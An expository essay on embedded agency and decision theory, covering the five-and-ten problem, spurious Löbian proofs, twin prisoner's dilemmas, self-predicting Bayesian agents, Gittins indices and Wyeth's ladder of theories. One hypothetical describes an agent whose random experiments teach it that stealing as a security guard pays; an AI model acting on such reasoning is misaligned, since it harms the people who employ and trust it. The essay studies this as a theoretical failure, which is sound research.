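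A finite memory cannot hold a perfect image of a world that contains it, because it has fewer parts than that world. Some fractals do contain exact miniatures of themselves, but they have infinitely many parts. An infinite memory could match its parts to those of the entire world in the same way that every whole number can be paired with an even number, although the even numbers are only some of the whole numbers.

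A finite agent cannot keep an exact record of a world that, for all it knows, could be in more states than its memory can. This rules out an exact model of Savage's grand world, which he already considered beyond human ability, but an agent can still have a complete model of a smaller problem. A person playing tic-tac-toe is a small part of the physical world, yet she has a complete model of the game because the state of her neurons makes no difference to which lines win. Being embedded in the world makes a particular problem harder only if something about the agent, apart from the act it takes, affects the consequences.

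### Predictions the agent can read

Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who wants to map a road still under construction. The builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. No map the mapmaker publishes can be accurate, however much he knows about the builders.

The same can happen with a prediction of an agent's own action. Suppose a $5 bill and a $10 bill lie on a table, and a predictor tells Emmy which one she will take. She can respond in four ways.

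| Emmy's rule | Announcements that would come true |
|---|---|
| Always take the $5 | "$5" |
| Always take the $10 | "$10" |
| Take the bill the predictor names | Either |
| Take the other bill | Neither |

If f(p) is the bill Emmy takes after hearing the prediction p, then an announcement is correct when f(p) = p. No announcement is correct for an agent that always does the opposite of what is predicted. This is the diagonal argument, and it also applies if Emmy makes the prediction herself and consults it before acting. More memory or computing power would not make a correct announcement possible.

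The argument shows that no predictor can always be right about an agent if it announces every prediction before the act and the agent reliably does the opposite. A predictor that does not announce its predictions can still be right about Emmy every time. If Emmy has no urge to defy the prediction, she can also predict herself correctly, as most people do when they say they will take the $10.

It also matters that she has only two possible acts. Suppose a poll announces that a share p of voters will support a candidate, some supporters then stay at home, and the candidate gets 0.6 − 0.2p. A poll that announces 50% will be correct. There is always at least one correct announcement if p can be any number from 0 to 1 and the result changes continuously with p. Reflective oracles avoid contradiction similarly, by randomising.

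An agent that goes along with predictions has a different problem. If Emmy takes whichever bill the predictor names, the predictor can make her take the $5 by predicting it. But as Demski and Garrabrant point out, Emmy chooses how she responds to predictions. If she always takes the $10, the only correct prediction is that she will take the $10, which is the prediction she wants.

### The five-and-ten problem

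Without the predictor, Emmy chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and she cares only about money. This decision has two acts, one state and known consequences, so she should obviously take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant use it to show how hard it is to write down a general method of choosing for an agent that can reason about itself.

Suppose Emmy values an act by the money she expects given that she takes it. For this she needs conditional probabilities, and the probability of B given A is

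P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

If she is certain that she will take the $10, the probability that she takes the $5 is 0. The formula then gives 0/0 for the value of taking the $5, so she can't compare it with the value of taking the $10.

An agent could try to prove what each act would lead to. Demski and Garrabrant describe a universe program U, which pays out whatever the agent takes, and an agent program A, which has access to the code of both programs.

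1. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if A takes the $5, U pays x, and if A takes the $10, U pays y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5.
3. If it finds no such proof in the time allowed, it takes the $10.

If A searches for long enough, it takes the $5, even though U really pays 5 for the $5 and 10 for the $10. Two facts about logic explain why. In standard logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false. And Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if a sufficiently strong system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P.

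Let P be the statement "if A takes the $5, U pays 5, and if A takes the $10, U pays 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. A will find it and, since 5 is greater than 0, take the $5.
2. U then pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. A does not take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true. The system in which A searches for proofs can prove this too.
5. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
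6. A finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious, although every step is valid. A has proved that it gets nothing if it takes the $10, which is true only because A takes the $5. Thinking for longer does not correct the mistake, whereas a version of A that stops early takes the $10.

Requiring a proof to take the $10, as the program already does for the $5, doesn't reliably solve the problem. A program that acts on the shortest proof it can find about both bills takes the $10 in this simple universe, because it finds the sensible proof first. But someone could rewrite U so that it pays the same amounts after a long and complicated calculation. The sensible proof would have to follow that calculation, while a spurious proof could skip it and stay short, so the program may find the spurious proof first.

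Another response is to change the logic. In relevance logics, a false statement does not imply every other statement, so the third step of the argument fails. That may block this particular proof, but the agent would still need some way to determine what would happen if it took the bill it is not going to take.

An agent that is never certain of its own act, because its hardware might fail, avoids dividing by zero when it conditions on that act, but the values it computes may be absurd. Suppose the left path is worth 5 to Emmy and the right path is worth 10. She always goes left unless a cosmic ray damages her circuits, which happens once in a million trips. She then goes right and walks off a cliff, which is worth −100. Her expected value given that she goes right is therefore −100, so she keeps going left.

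She would learn the truth if she occasionally took the path on the right at random. Demski and Garrabrant think this works in many cases, provided that similar choices recur and she cannot predict when she will experiment. But a random act can have different consequences from the same act done as a policy. In their example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might hire an agent that would steal only rarely and at random, so the agent's experiments could teach it that stealing is profitable, even though nobody would hire it if it adopted stealing as a policy.

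Demski and Garrabrant do not expect intelligent machines to leave $10 bills on tables. People easily take the $10, even if they can imagine taking the $5 only by supposing that they have gone blind. We can also solve the problem easily from outside, by trying different agents in it and seeing which gets the most money. But this requires dividing the world into an agent and everything else, and Emmy has to make that division from inside the world. She can get the decision wrong even with a complete model and plenty of computing power.

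### A world that contains a copy

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, Emmy plays a single round against an exact copy of herself. The table shows her payoffs, using numbers from later work by Meulemans and colleagues.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Emmy cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Emmy defects | 3 | 1 |

Emmy gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the copy does. Under causal decision theory, an act's value depends on what it brings about, so she should defect. But the copy runs the same program in the same situation, so it will do whatever she does, and the only possible results are 2 for each or 1 for each. She should therefore cooperate under evidential decision theory, which values an act by how good it would be to learn that one had done it. If the copy is imperfect and matches her act with probability q, cooperating has an expected value of 2q and defecting has q + 3(1 − q)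 = 3 − 2q, so an evidential reasoner cooperates if q is above 3/4.

A causal decision theorist can argue that Emmy's choice has no effect on her copy, so she would have been better off defecting. An evidential decision theorist can answer that agents who reason this way always get 1 against their copies, while cooperators get 2. The causal theorist can reply that cooperators do well because their opponents cooperate, not because their own cooperation helps them. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that Emmy has "logical control" over exact copies, and less of it over agents that merely resemble her, but they do not know how this would work. Everyone agrees that Emmy should take the $10 in the five-and-ten problem, but people disagree about whether she should cooperate with her copy.

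Choosing a policy in advance can help with some problems of this kind. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows only low cards, Bob can tell that a hidden card is high, so she loses nothing half the time and $1 the other half, an average of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob says 1/2 and she always loses 25 cents. She therefore does better on average if she decides before the draw never to show her card and keeps to that plan, even though she would rather show a low card once she holds it.

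Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent follows the policy that would have seemed best beforehand. Demski and Garrabrant say it does well in problems with copies and predictors. But it requires an earlier self who could foresee every situation. The boat's owner, for example, had never thought of the icebox drain, so she could not have planned what to do if she discovered it.

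### Savage's acts and Jeffrey's propositions

The problem of the copy is hard to state in Savage's framework, which gives each state the same probability whichever act Emmy chooses. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p to Emmy and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p, which is always 1 more. The framework has probabilities for states but none for Emmy's own acts, so she cannot express the belief that her act and the copy's will match.

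Savage also requires an agent to rank acts that she considers impossible. His omelet problem has two states, in which the sixth egg is either good or rotten, and six consequences. In his theory, every way of assigning consequences to states is an act, which gives 6² = 36 acts, although the cook can perform only three. One of the others produces a six-egg omelet if the sixth egg is rotten and ruins the omelet if the egg is good.

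Savage needs such acts because he derives an agent's probabilities from her bets. To find out whether the man thinks the egg is probably good, we can ask which of two acts he prefers. One gives him the six-egg omelet if the egg is good and a ruined omelet if it is rotten. The other does the reverse, which nothing he can actually do with an egg would achieve. A defender can treat the impossible acts as harmless thought experiments, which seems fair for eggs. This defense is less satisfactory for an agent facing an exact copy of herself, because she has to give weight to outcomes in which she and the copy act differently.

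In the 1960s, Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed a framework that does not separate acts from states. An agent has a single set of propositions, such as "it will rain", "the copy cooperates" and "I cooperate". Each has a probability, and she ranks them by how much she would welcome learning that they are true. The desirability of a proposition A is

U(A) = v(A) / P(A)

where P(A) is its probability and v(A) is the sum, over all the ways in which A could be true, of the probability of each way times its value. U(A) is therefore the average value of those ways, weighted by how likely they are.

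Suppose Emmy faces an imperfect copy and has the following beliefs.

| Outcome | Probability | Value to Emmy |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.45 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0.45 | 1 |
| Only Emmy defects | 0.05 | 3 |
| Only the copy defects | 0.05 | 0 |

The desirability of "I cooperate" is (0.45 × 2 + 0.05 × 0) / 0.5 = 1.8, and that of "I defect" is (0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 3) / 0.5 = 1.2. The theory's main axiom, averaging, requires that if two propositions cannot both be true, the proposition that one or the other is true ranks between them. A traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok should find "Cardiff or Bangkok" worse than Cardiff and better than Bangkok. The agent leaves out any proposition she considers impossible, so she need not rank magical omelets. For the same reason, the last two rows of the table disappear when the copy is exact.

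But leaving out impossible propositions causes trouble when one of them describes an option the agent has. If Emmy is certain that she will take the $10, the proposition "I take the $5" has probability 0, so it drops out of her set and the calculation again gives 0/0. The framework also does not settle the dispute about the copy. An evidential theorist chooses the act with the highest desirability, while a causal theorist can keep the same propositions and probabilities but calculate the effects of acting differently.

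The framework also doesn't explain why Emmy should regard "I cooperate" as up to her and "it will rain" as not, since both are simply propositions. In its standard form, it assumes that she can divide propositions into more specific ones without end, which requires an infinite set of propositions that no finite agent could store.

### Agents that predict themselves

In November 2025, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, described Bayesian agents that include themselves in their hypotheses. For an ordinary Bayesian agent, a hypothesis is an environment, which gives probabilities for what the agent will observe after each act. For these agents, a hypothesis is a universe λ, which gives probabilities for the agent's own acts as well. After a history h, the agent revises the weight w of each universe when it acts, not only when it observes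 something:

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

Here λ(a | h) is the probability that universe λ assigns to act a, and ρ(a | h) is the weighted average of these probabilities over all the universes. To evaluate an act, the agent revises its weights as if it had just seen itself perform that act, then calculates the rewards it expects. Meulemans and colleagues thus adopt evidential decision theory. They argue that causal reasoning suits an agent that intervenes in the world from outside, but that an embedded agent's deliberation is itself an event in the world.

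They illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which two agents care only about the current round. Each agent starts with a probability α that the other is a copy of itself, and assumes that otherwise the other's strategy is an independent draw from the same pool as its own. Let β be its current probability that the other is a copy. With the payoffs above, defecting earns the agent 1 more whatever the other does. But the probability that the other cooperates is higher by β given that the agent cooperates than given that it defects, and the other's cooperation is worth 2 to the agent. The agent therefore cooperates if 2β is greater than 1, that is, if it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

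The two agents really are identical, so they always make the same choice, and each match is evidence that they are copies. If m is the probability that a strategy from the pool would have defected in every round so far, then after nothing but mutual defection

β = α / (α + (1 − α) · m)

Suppose α is 0.2. A tenth of the strategies in the pool always defect against a defector. In each round, half of the others that have not yet cooperated cooperate for the first time.

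| Rounds of mutual defection | m | β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.2125 | 0.54 |

The agents defect for three rounds and cooperate from then on. If α were 0.05, β could never exceed 0.35, and they would defect forever.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that if an agent gives positive weight to the true universe, including its own behaviour, its predictions of its observations and acts converge to the correct probabilities. They also prove that if several such agents play a repeated game in which they know their own payoffs and see each other's acts, the agents come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium". In this equilibrium, each agent does the best it can according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs are nearly correct about what will actually happen. Permanent cooperation and permanent defection between copies can both be equilibria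 of this kind.

Ensuring that the agent gives the true universe positive weight is the grain-of-truth problem again, except that its list of hypotheses must now also cover its own behaviour. According to Meulemans and colleagues, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter found that when an agent uses Solomonoff's ordinary prior to predict its actions and observations together, its own behaviour is not on its list. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this problem by using reflective oracles or a related device of their own, the reflective universal inductor.

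Self-prediction can also reduce how much an agent has to plan. One such agent looks only one step ahead and assumes that it will then behave as its model of itself predicts. Under further assumptions, it acts as a full planner would.

The agent avoids dividing by zero because it gives every possible history some probability, for example by including a universe in which everything happens at random. But its beliefs about acts it never takes can still be unreasonable. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, there are beliefs that make the policy optimal, because the agent treats any departure from it as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. In a version of the five-and-ten problem that uses probabilities instead of proofs, Emmy could take the $5 forever because she believes that she would take the $10 only in a universe that pays nothing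 for it.

Their solution to the single-round twin dilemma also depends on what Emmy believes would happen if she defected, which she never does. She assigns probability 1 − ε to both players cooperating and ε to both defecting, and ε shrinks to zero. She therefore expects 1 from defecting and 2 from cooperating, so she cooperates. If she had instead assigned ε to the case in which only she defects, she would expect 3 from defecting. In the limit, both sets of beliefs predict mutual cooperation with certainty, so she cannot tell which is right by observing it. The first is more natural when the other player is an exact copy of her, but she has to make that judgement beforehand.

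Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses supports a large α. They prove that under a Solomonoff prior, an agent's beliefs about itself and about its environment are always linked, and that for some universes the link is arbitrarily strong. The intuition is that a program for a universe with two copies of an agent has to describe the agent only once, while two different agents would take about twice as long to describe.

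That conclusion seems too quick. If a strategy takes 20 bits to describe, a universe with two copies is about a million times more probable than a universe with one particular pair of different strategies. But the opponent may have any of up to a million different strategies of that length, so the total probability that it is not a copy can be just as high as the probability that it is. α depends more on how many bits it takes to specify "the other agent is a copy" than on the length of the strategy.

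Meulemans and colleagues also acknowledge that their universal agents are uncomputable and must all use the same oracle, and that any practical approximation will probably exclude the true universe from the possibilities it considers. They note, too, that their work does not address how an agent can safely change its own goals or decision procedure.

### Is a good approximation enough?

If Demski and Garrabrant are right that embedded agents face problems "different in kind" from AIXI's, approximating AIXI will not be enough. A natural reply is that a hypothesis can be useful without being complete. A boat owner can believe that a seal is leaking without describing every atom of the boat or of her own brain. She can treat her hypothesis as a partial description and judge it by the observations it covers. If she updates by Bayes' rule, her predictions will also be nearly as good as those of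 the best hypothesis she is considering, even if all her hypotheses are false.

This seems to answer the size argument, although partial knowledge can make updating itself harder. To update on a wet morning, an agent needs to know how probable each hypothesis makes a wet morning. MIRI points out that an agent who knows the true physics but cannot work out its consequences does not know how much credit to give it. Such an agent could assign probabilities to the consequences and update whenever it proves something. But no computable set of probabilities is consistent with everything that follows from a sufficiently rich theory, and the agent's beliefs may swing back and forth and never settle. Logical induction, developed by Garrabrant and others, uses a weaker standard. Roughly, it protects the agent only against bets that someone could work out quickly. This is still a form of approximation,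 but its standard is no longer that of an ideal Bayesian.

The case for a difference in kind is stronger for choice. More computation normally brings an approximation closer to the right answer, but in the five-and-ten problem a longer search moves program A from the right act to the wrong one. An agent that ignores that it is part of the world would draw up a table with two rows and take the $10. Alexei's method works well there, and the problem arises when the agent tries to include itself in its model.

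An agent can treat itself as outside the world it models, and this is a good approximation if the rest of the world responds only to what the agent does, not to how it decides. Leaks in a boat meet this condition, but copies of the agent and interviewers who can read its source code do not. Meulemans and colleagues think similarities between agents will matter in practice, because many AI agents share the same underlying model. People also disagree about which act is right when an agent faces copies of itself, so it is unclear what an approximation should be close to in that case.

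The agents of Meulemans and colleagues offer one answer. If we accept their ideal, the problem again becomes one of updating over a list of hypotheses, and we could judge a limited agent by how closely it matches the ideal. That would considerably narrow the difference in kind. But a causal decision theorist would reject the ideal, and someone who accepts it still has to specify what the agent believes about acts it never takes. Random experiments can provide some evidence about those acts, but as with the applicant who steals on impulse, that evidence may not apply to acts the agent chooses deliberately.

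## Whether problem size is one scale or several

A Go program runs out of time long before it has analysed the game, but Emmy can take the wrong bill even with a complete model and time to spare. If problem size is a single scale, one of these difficulties should rank above the other, and it is hard to see which. Four cases help because each isolates one thing that can make a problem hard.

### Four cases

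Full-size Go has far more positions than any computer could search, but the rules determine all of them and the player is not part of the board, so she lacks only computation. The twin prisoner's dilemma has four outcomes and needs only simple arithmetic, but one player is a copy of the other, so each player's environment includes a copy of her.

In another game, a screen displays a computer program and the agent bets on whether it will eventually halt or run forever. A correct bet pays 1. Those are all the rules, yet no algorithm bets correctly on every program, a result that goes back to Alan Turing in 1936. Even short programs can be hard to bet on. For example, a short program can check each even number from 4 upwards and halt if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have been trying to prove the conjecture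 since 1742.

A faster computer helps with some of these bets. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that a Turing machine (a simple model of a computer) with five internal states and two symbols, started on a blank tape, either halts within 47,176,870 steps or never halts. A laptop can run that many steps in seconds, so betting on these machines is easy. But at least one machine with six states halts only after more than 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on, steps, with fifteen tens in all.

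The remaining case is a row of slot machines with unknown odds. The player has a prior for each machine's odds and wants to maximize the discounted total of winnings. Because the odds are a hidden state, the problem is partially observable, and no fast method is known for such problems in general. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) repeat a story in which a colleague asked a well-known researcher how he would react to news that someone had solved the slot-machine problem, and he replied that it was not the kind of problem that can be solved.

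### The Gittins index

John Gittins solved it in the 1970s by comparing each machine with an imaginary safe machine that pays a fixed amount λ per play. A machine's Gittins index is the value of λ at which the player would be indifferent between playing the safe machine forever and trying the uncertain one, with the option of switching to the safe one later. The best policy is to play the machine with the highest index on each turn.

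Suppose a machine is equally likely to pay 1 every time or never, and γ is 0.9. The safe machine is worth 10λ. One play of the uncertain machine reveals which kind it is. If it pays, it is worth 10 in total, and if it doesn't, the player switches to the safe machine from the next play, which is worth 9λ. She is indifferent when

10λ = ½ · 10 + ½ · 9λ

so the index is 10/11, or about 0.91. She should try this machine before one that reliably pays 0.9, although it pays only 0.5 on average, because she can abandon it after one bad play.

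If a slot machine's probability of winning can be anything between 0 and 1, its Gittins index depends on its record of wins and losses. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, calculated a table of the index for all 5,151 possible records of up to 100 plays in just over four minutes. Ten such machines have about 10^37 combined records, but a player who starts with the same prior for each needs only that one table, because she can look up each machine's index and play the machine with the highest.

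Simpler rules can fail, as an example from Scully and Terenin shows. A player has a prize worth 10 and may open boxes, at a cost of 1 each, before keeping only the best prize. Box A holds 14 with probability 1/2, box B holds 18 with probability 1/5, and otherwise they are empty. If she could open only one box, she should choose A, which would gain her 1 on average, against 0.6 for B. But B has the higher index, 13 against 12, and opening B first is worth 11.4, against 11.3 for starting with A. If she opens A first and finds 14, opening B is no longer worth the cost, so she stops without learning whether it holds 18.

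Scully and Terenin call the theorem "rather fragile". It requires the machines to be independent and to change only when played. *LP-based policies for restless bandits* (2021) notes that if unplayed machines change too, finding the exact solution is PSPACE-hard even when the player knows all the probabilities. So a problem with unknown probabilities can be tractable while a similar one with known probabilities is not.

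### The cases against the four requirements

None of the four cases leaves out a state, so the table adds the boat with the icebox drain.

| Case | Has listed every relevant state | Knows the consequences or their probabilities | Can compute the best act | Stands outside what it models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size Go | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Slot machines, with a prior | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
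| Slot machines, without a prior | Yes | No | No agreed method | Yes |
| Betting on whether a program halts | Yes | Debatable | Not in general, on any computer | Usually |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Yes | Payoffs yes, probabilities disputed | Yes, once she knows how to value an act | No |
| Boat with an unsuspected drain | No | No | Only for the states she has listed | Yes |

With a prior, the slot machines meet all four requirements, so they are a small-world problem even though their odds are unknown. Go and the twin dilemma fail different requirements, which suggests that the requirements measure different things.

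The halting game makes the columns look less separate. The program on the screen determines what a bet on "halts" will pay, but the agent may be unable to work out the payoff. One could say that she doesn't know the consequence of her act, or that she knows the rules but can't do the computation. Both describe the same gap in her knowledge, and both also apply to a move in Go.

The agent may also be part of the game. If she is herself a program, the program on the screen may run a copy of her to compute her bet on what it will do, and then do the opposite. This is the same diagonal argument that underlies Turing's result.

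### Three missing capacities

In the forum thread *Stupid Questions February 2017* (2017), a newcomer to Bayesian reasoning asked what happens when nobody has thought of the true hypothesis, giving the example of a culture with no concept of psychosomatic illness, where people attribute every headache to cancer or a cold. The commenter Vaniver answered that most Bayesian reasoning takes place in small worlds, where the agent has thought of every hypothesis and knows all the logical consequences of her beliefs. A real agent has neither kind of knowledge, and she is also part of the world she is reasoning about.

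This division fits most of the cases in the table. The boat's owner lacks a hypothesis, the Go player can't work out all the logical consequences of the rules, and Emmy is part of the problem she is trying to solve. The slot-machine player has none of these difficulties if she has a prior. Without one, she doesn't clearly fit the division, because she can list every possible value of the odds but has no grounds for weighting them.

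A single scale of problem size also groups Go with the halting game, although a large enough finite computation would solve Go and no finite computation would solve the halting game. An agent that is part of the world has several different difficulties. Demski and Garrabrant treat fitting a model of the world inside the agent separately from the agent's reasoning about itself. Emmy has only the second difficulty when she faces her twin, because a table of four outcomes is small enough for anyone to remember.

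A universal prior would supply the hypotheses an agent is missing, but one objection is that it presupposes logical omniscience and unlimited time. The objection is fair, and it also suggests that an agent can partly trade a shortage of hypotheses for a shortage of reasoning ability and time.

### Wyeth's ladder

Cole Wyeth's *action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory* divides theories of rational choice by how much of the agent the environment can respond to.

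| Theory of | What the environment can respond to | Example | General solution, in Wyeth's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | What the agent does | Go | Arguably AIXI |
| Policies | Also how it would act in other situations | Newcomb's problem | None so far |
| Agents | Also its program and hardware | Designing the best program for a given machine | None |

In Newcomb's problem, a player may take a closed box alone or together with an open box that contains $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Wyeth would take only the closed box, because the predictor may work by simulating him, and he might be the simulation. If he gives this a probability of 1/2 and cares about what the real player wins, leaving the $1,000 has a 1/2 chance of causing a gain of $1 million, while taking it has a 1/2 chance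 of gaining $1,000. Even a causal decision theorist should then take only the closed box. But this reasoning fails if the predictor reads his neurons directly, and Wyeth says that a player who knew he was not in a simulation should take both boxes.

The difficulty of Newcomb's problem depends on how the predictor works, which the player may not know. A policy theory has to assume that the environment has access to the agent's policy but not to the program that produces it, and Wyeth finds this assumption rather far-fetched.

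Nate Soares gives an example in which the environment responds to the program. An agent faces a box of ten prizes and may take one, or take all ten after a very long calculation, but a thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent's hardware gives off too much heat. An agent that thinks too much therefore loses the prizes whatever it decides. Wyeth doubts that this is a serious problem for approximations of AIXI, since an agent that controls its own computations could learn which of them have bad results.

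The ladder is least helpful with the problems at the small end. Tic-tac-toe, Go and the halting game all involve an environment that responds to acts, so they share a rung, and the solution proposed for that rung is an agent that no computer can run. Wyeth acknowledges that intractable and undecidable problems are common among theories of action. He classes limits on computing under theories of agents, which seems right, but it means that Go can sit on any of the three rungs. The game responds to the program's speed when it is played on a clock, and it responded to KataGo's policy when the adversary could query KataGo's network.

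### One budget or several difficulties

Someone who favours a single scale can define a problem's size as the least time and memory an agent would need to solve it. Tic-tac-toe needs very little, checkers needed years on many computers, and Go needs more than anyone will ever have. Other failures can also look like shortages of time or memory. With unlimited computing, the boat's owner could use a universal prior, which would cover the drain. An agent that can't model itself in detail has too little memory to model a world that contains it. Even the halting game fits on the scale if we allow imaginary devices, since an agent with an oracle that identifies which ordinary programs halt would win every bet on them.

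The main objection is that more computation doesn't get around the diagonal argument. The number of positions in Go stays the same while computers improve, so each improvement brings a program closer to solving the game. But a halting oracle cannot determine which programs halt when those programs can consult the oracle itself. A stronger oracle can determine this, but it fails in the same way for programs that can consult the stronger oracle. Extra power also doesn't help a predictor whose announcements Emmy always defies.

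A defender can reply that no correct announcement exists, so the predictor is not at fault for failing to find one. This is reasonable, but it leaves the case without a place on the scale. The twin dilemma is hard to place for a different reason. Causal and evidential decision theorists can both finish their calculations in seconds, and more computation would not settle which calculation Emmy should use.

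Extra computing is also no help in some less contentious cases. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot that cleans up after a nuclear disaster. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in its circuits and makes it misbehave. Wyeth argues that AIXI would keep going back into these rooms because it plans its own actions instead of predicting them. Suppose a clean room is worth 10, an accident is worth −100, and radiation causes an accident on half of all visits. AIXI expects 10 because it plans to behave properly, but the true average is −45.

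Wyeth's alternative predicts its own acts and plans one step ahead, like one of the agents of Meulemans and colleagues, so it can learn that it misbehaves in such rooms and stay out. But it may do worse in another of his examples, where an agent that swims well wants to reach a nearby island. AIXI would plan to jump in and swim if it knows how the water behaves. The self-predicting agent may assign some probability to choosing to sink once it is in the water. If reaching the island is worth 1, staying 0 and drowning −10, it stays whenever that probability is above 1/11, and it never finds out that it would have swum.

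Both agents have unlimited computing power, and each can fail where the other succeeds, so neither fails for lack of it. A defender of the single scale could plausibly say that they lack the right hypotheses about themselves, but then problem size depends on what the agent's model contains as well as on its computing power. A faster computer, for example, would not have added the drain to the boat owner's list.

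The difficulties are harder to keep apart in practice. Wyeth warns that every agent inside a computationally limited universe is itself limited, so a theory of unlimited embedded agents may be a "theory of nothing". If we imagine giving the agent more and more computing power, the result may depend on how fast the environment grows alongside it.

*the entangled dimensions of decision theory 5* suggests how difficulties can be distinct but still depend on each other. It separates the questions of how an agent scores a gamble, what she supposes when she considers an act, and how her choices at different times fit together. It argues that demands for consistency limit which answers she can combine. Whether the environment responds to her whole plan or only to her acts matters repeatedly.

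Problem size seems to have several dimensions that affect one another. An agent that adopts a universal prior no longer lacks hypotheses but lacks the computing power to use them, and a bet on whether a program halts can become a bet about the agent itself. Ranking problems by the computing power they require gives a sensible order when they have a complete list of states, an agreed way to value acts and an environment that responds only to what the agent does. Tic-tac-toe then ranks below checkers, and checkers below Go. The same measure can't sensibly rank Go against the twin prisoner's dilemma.
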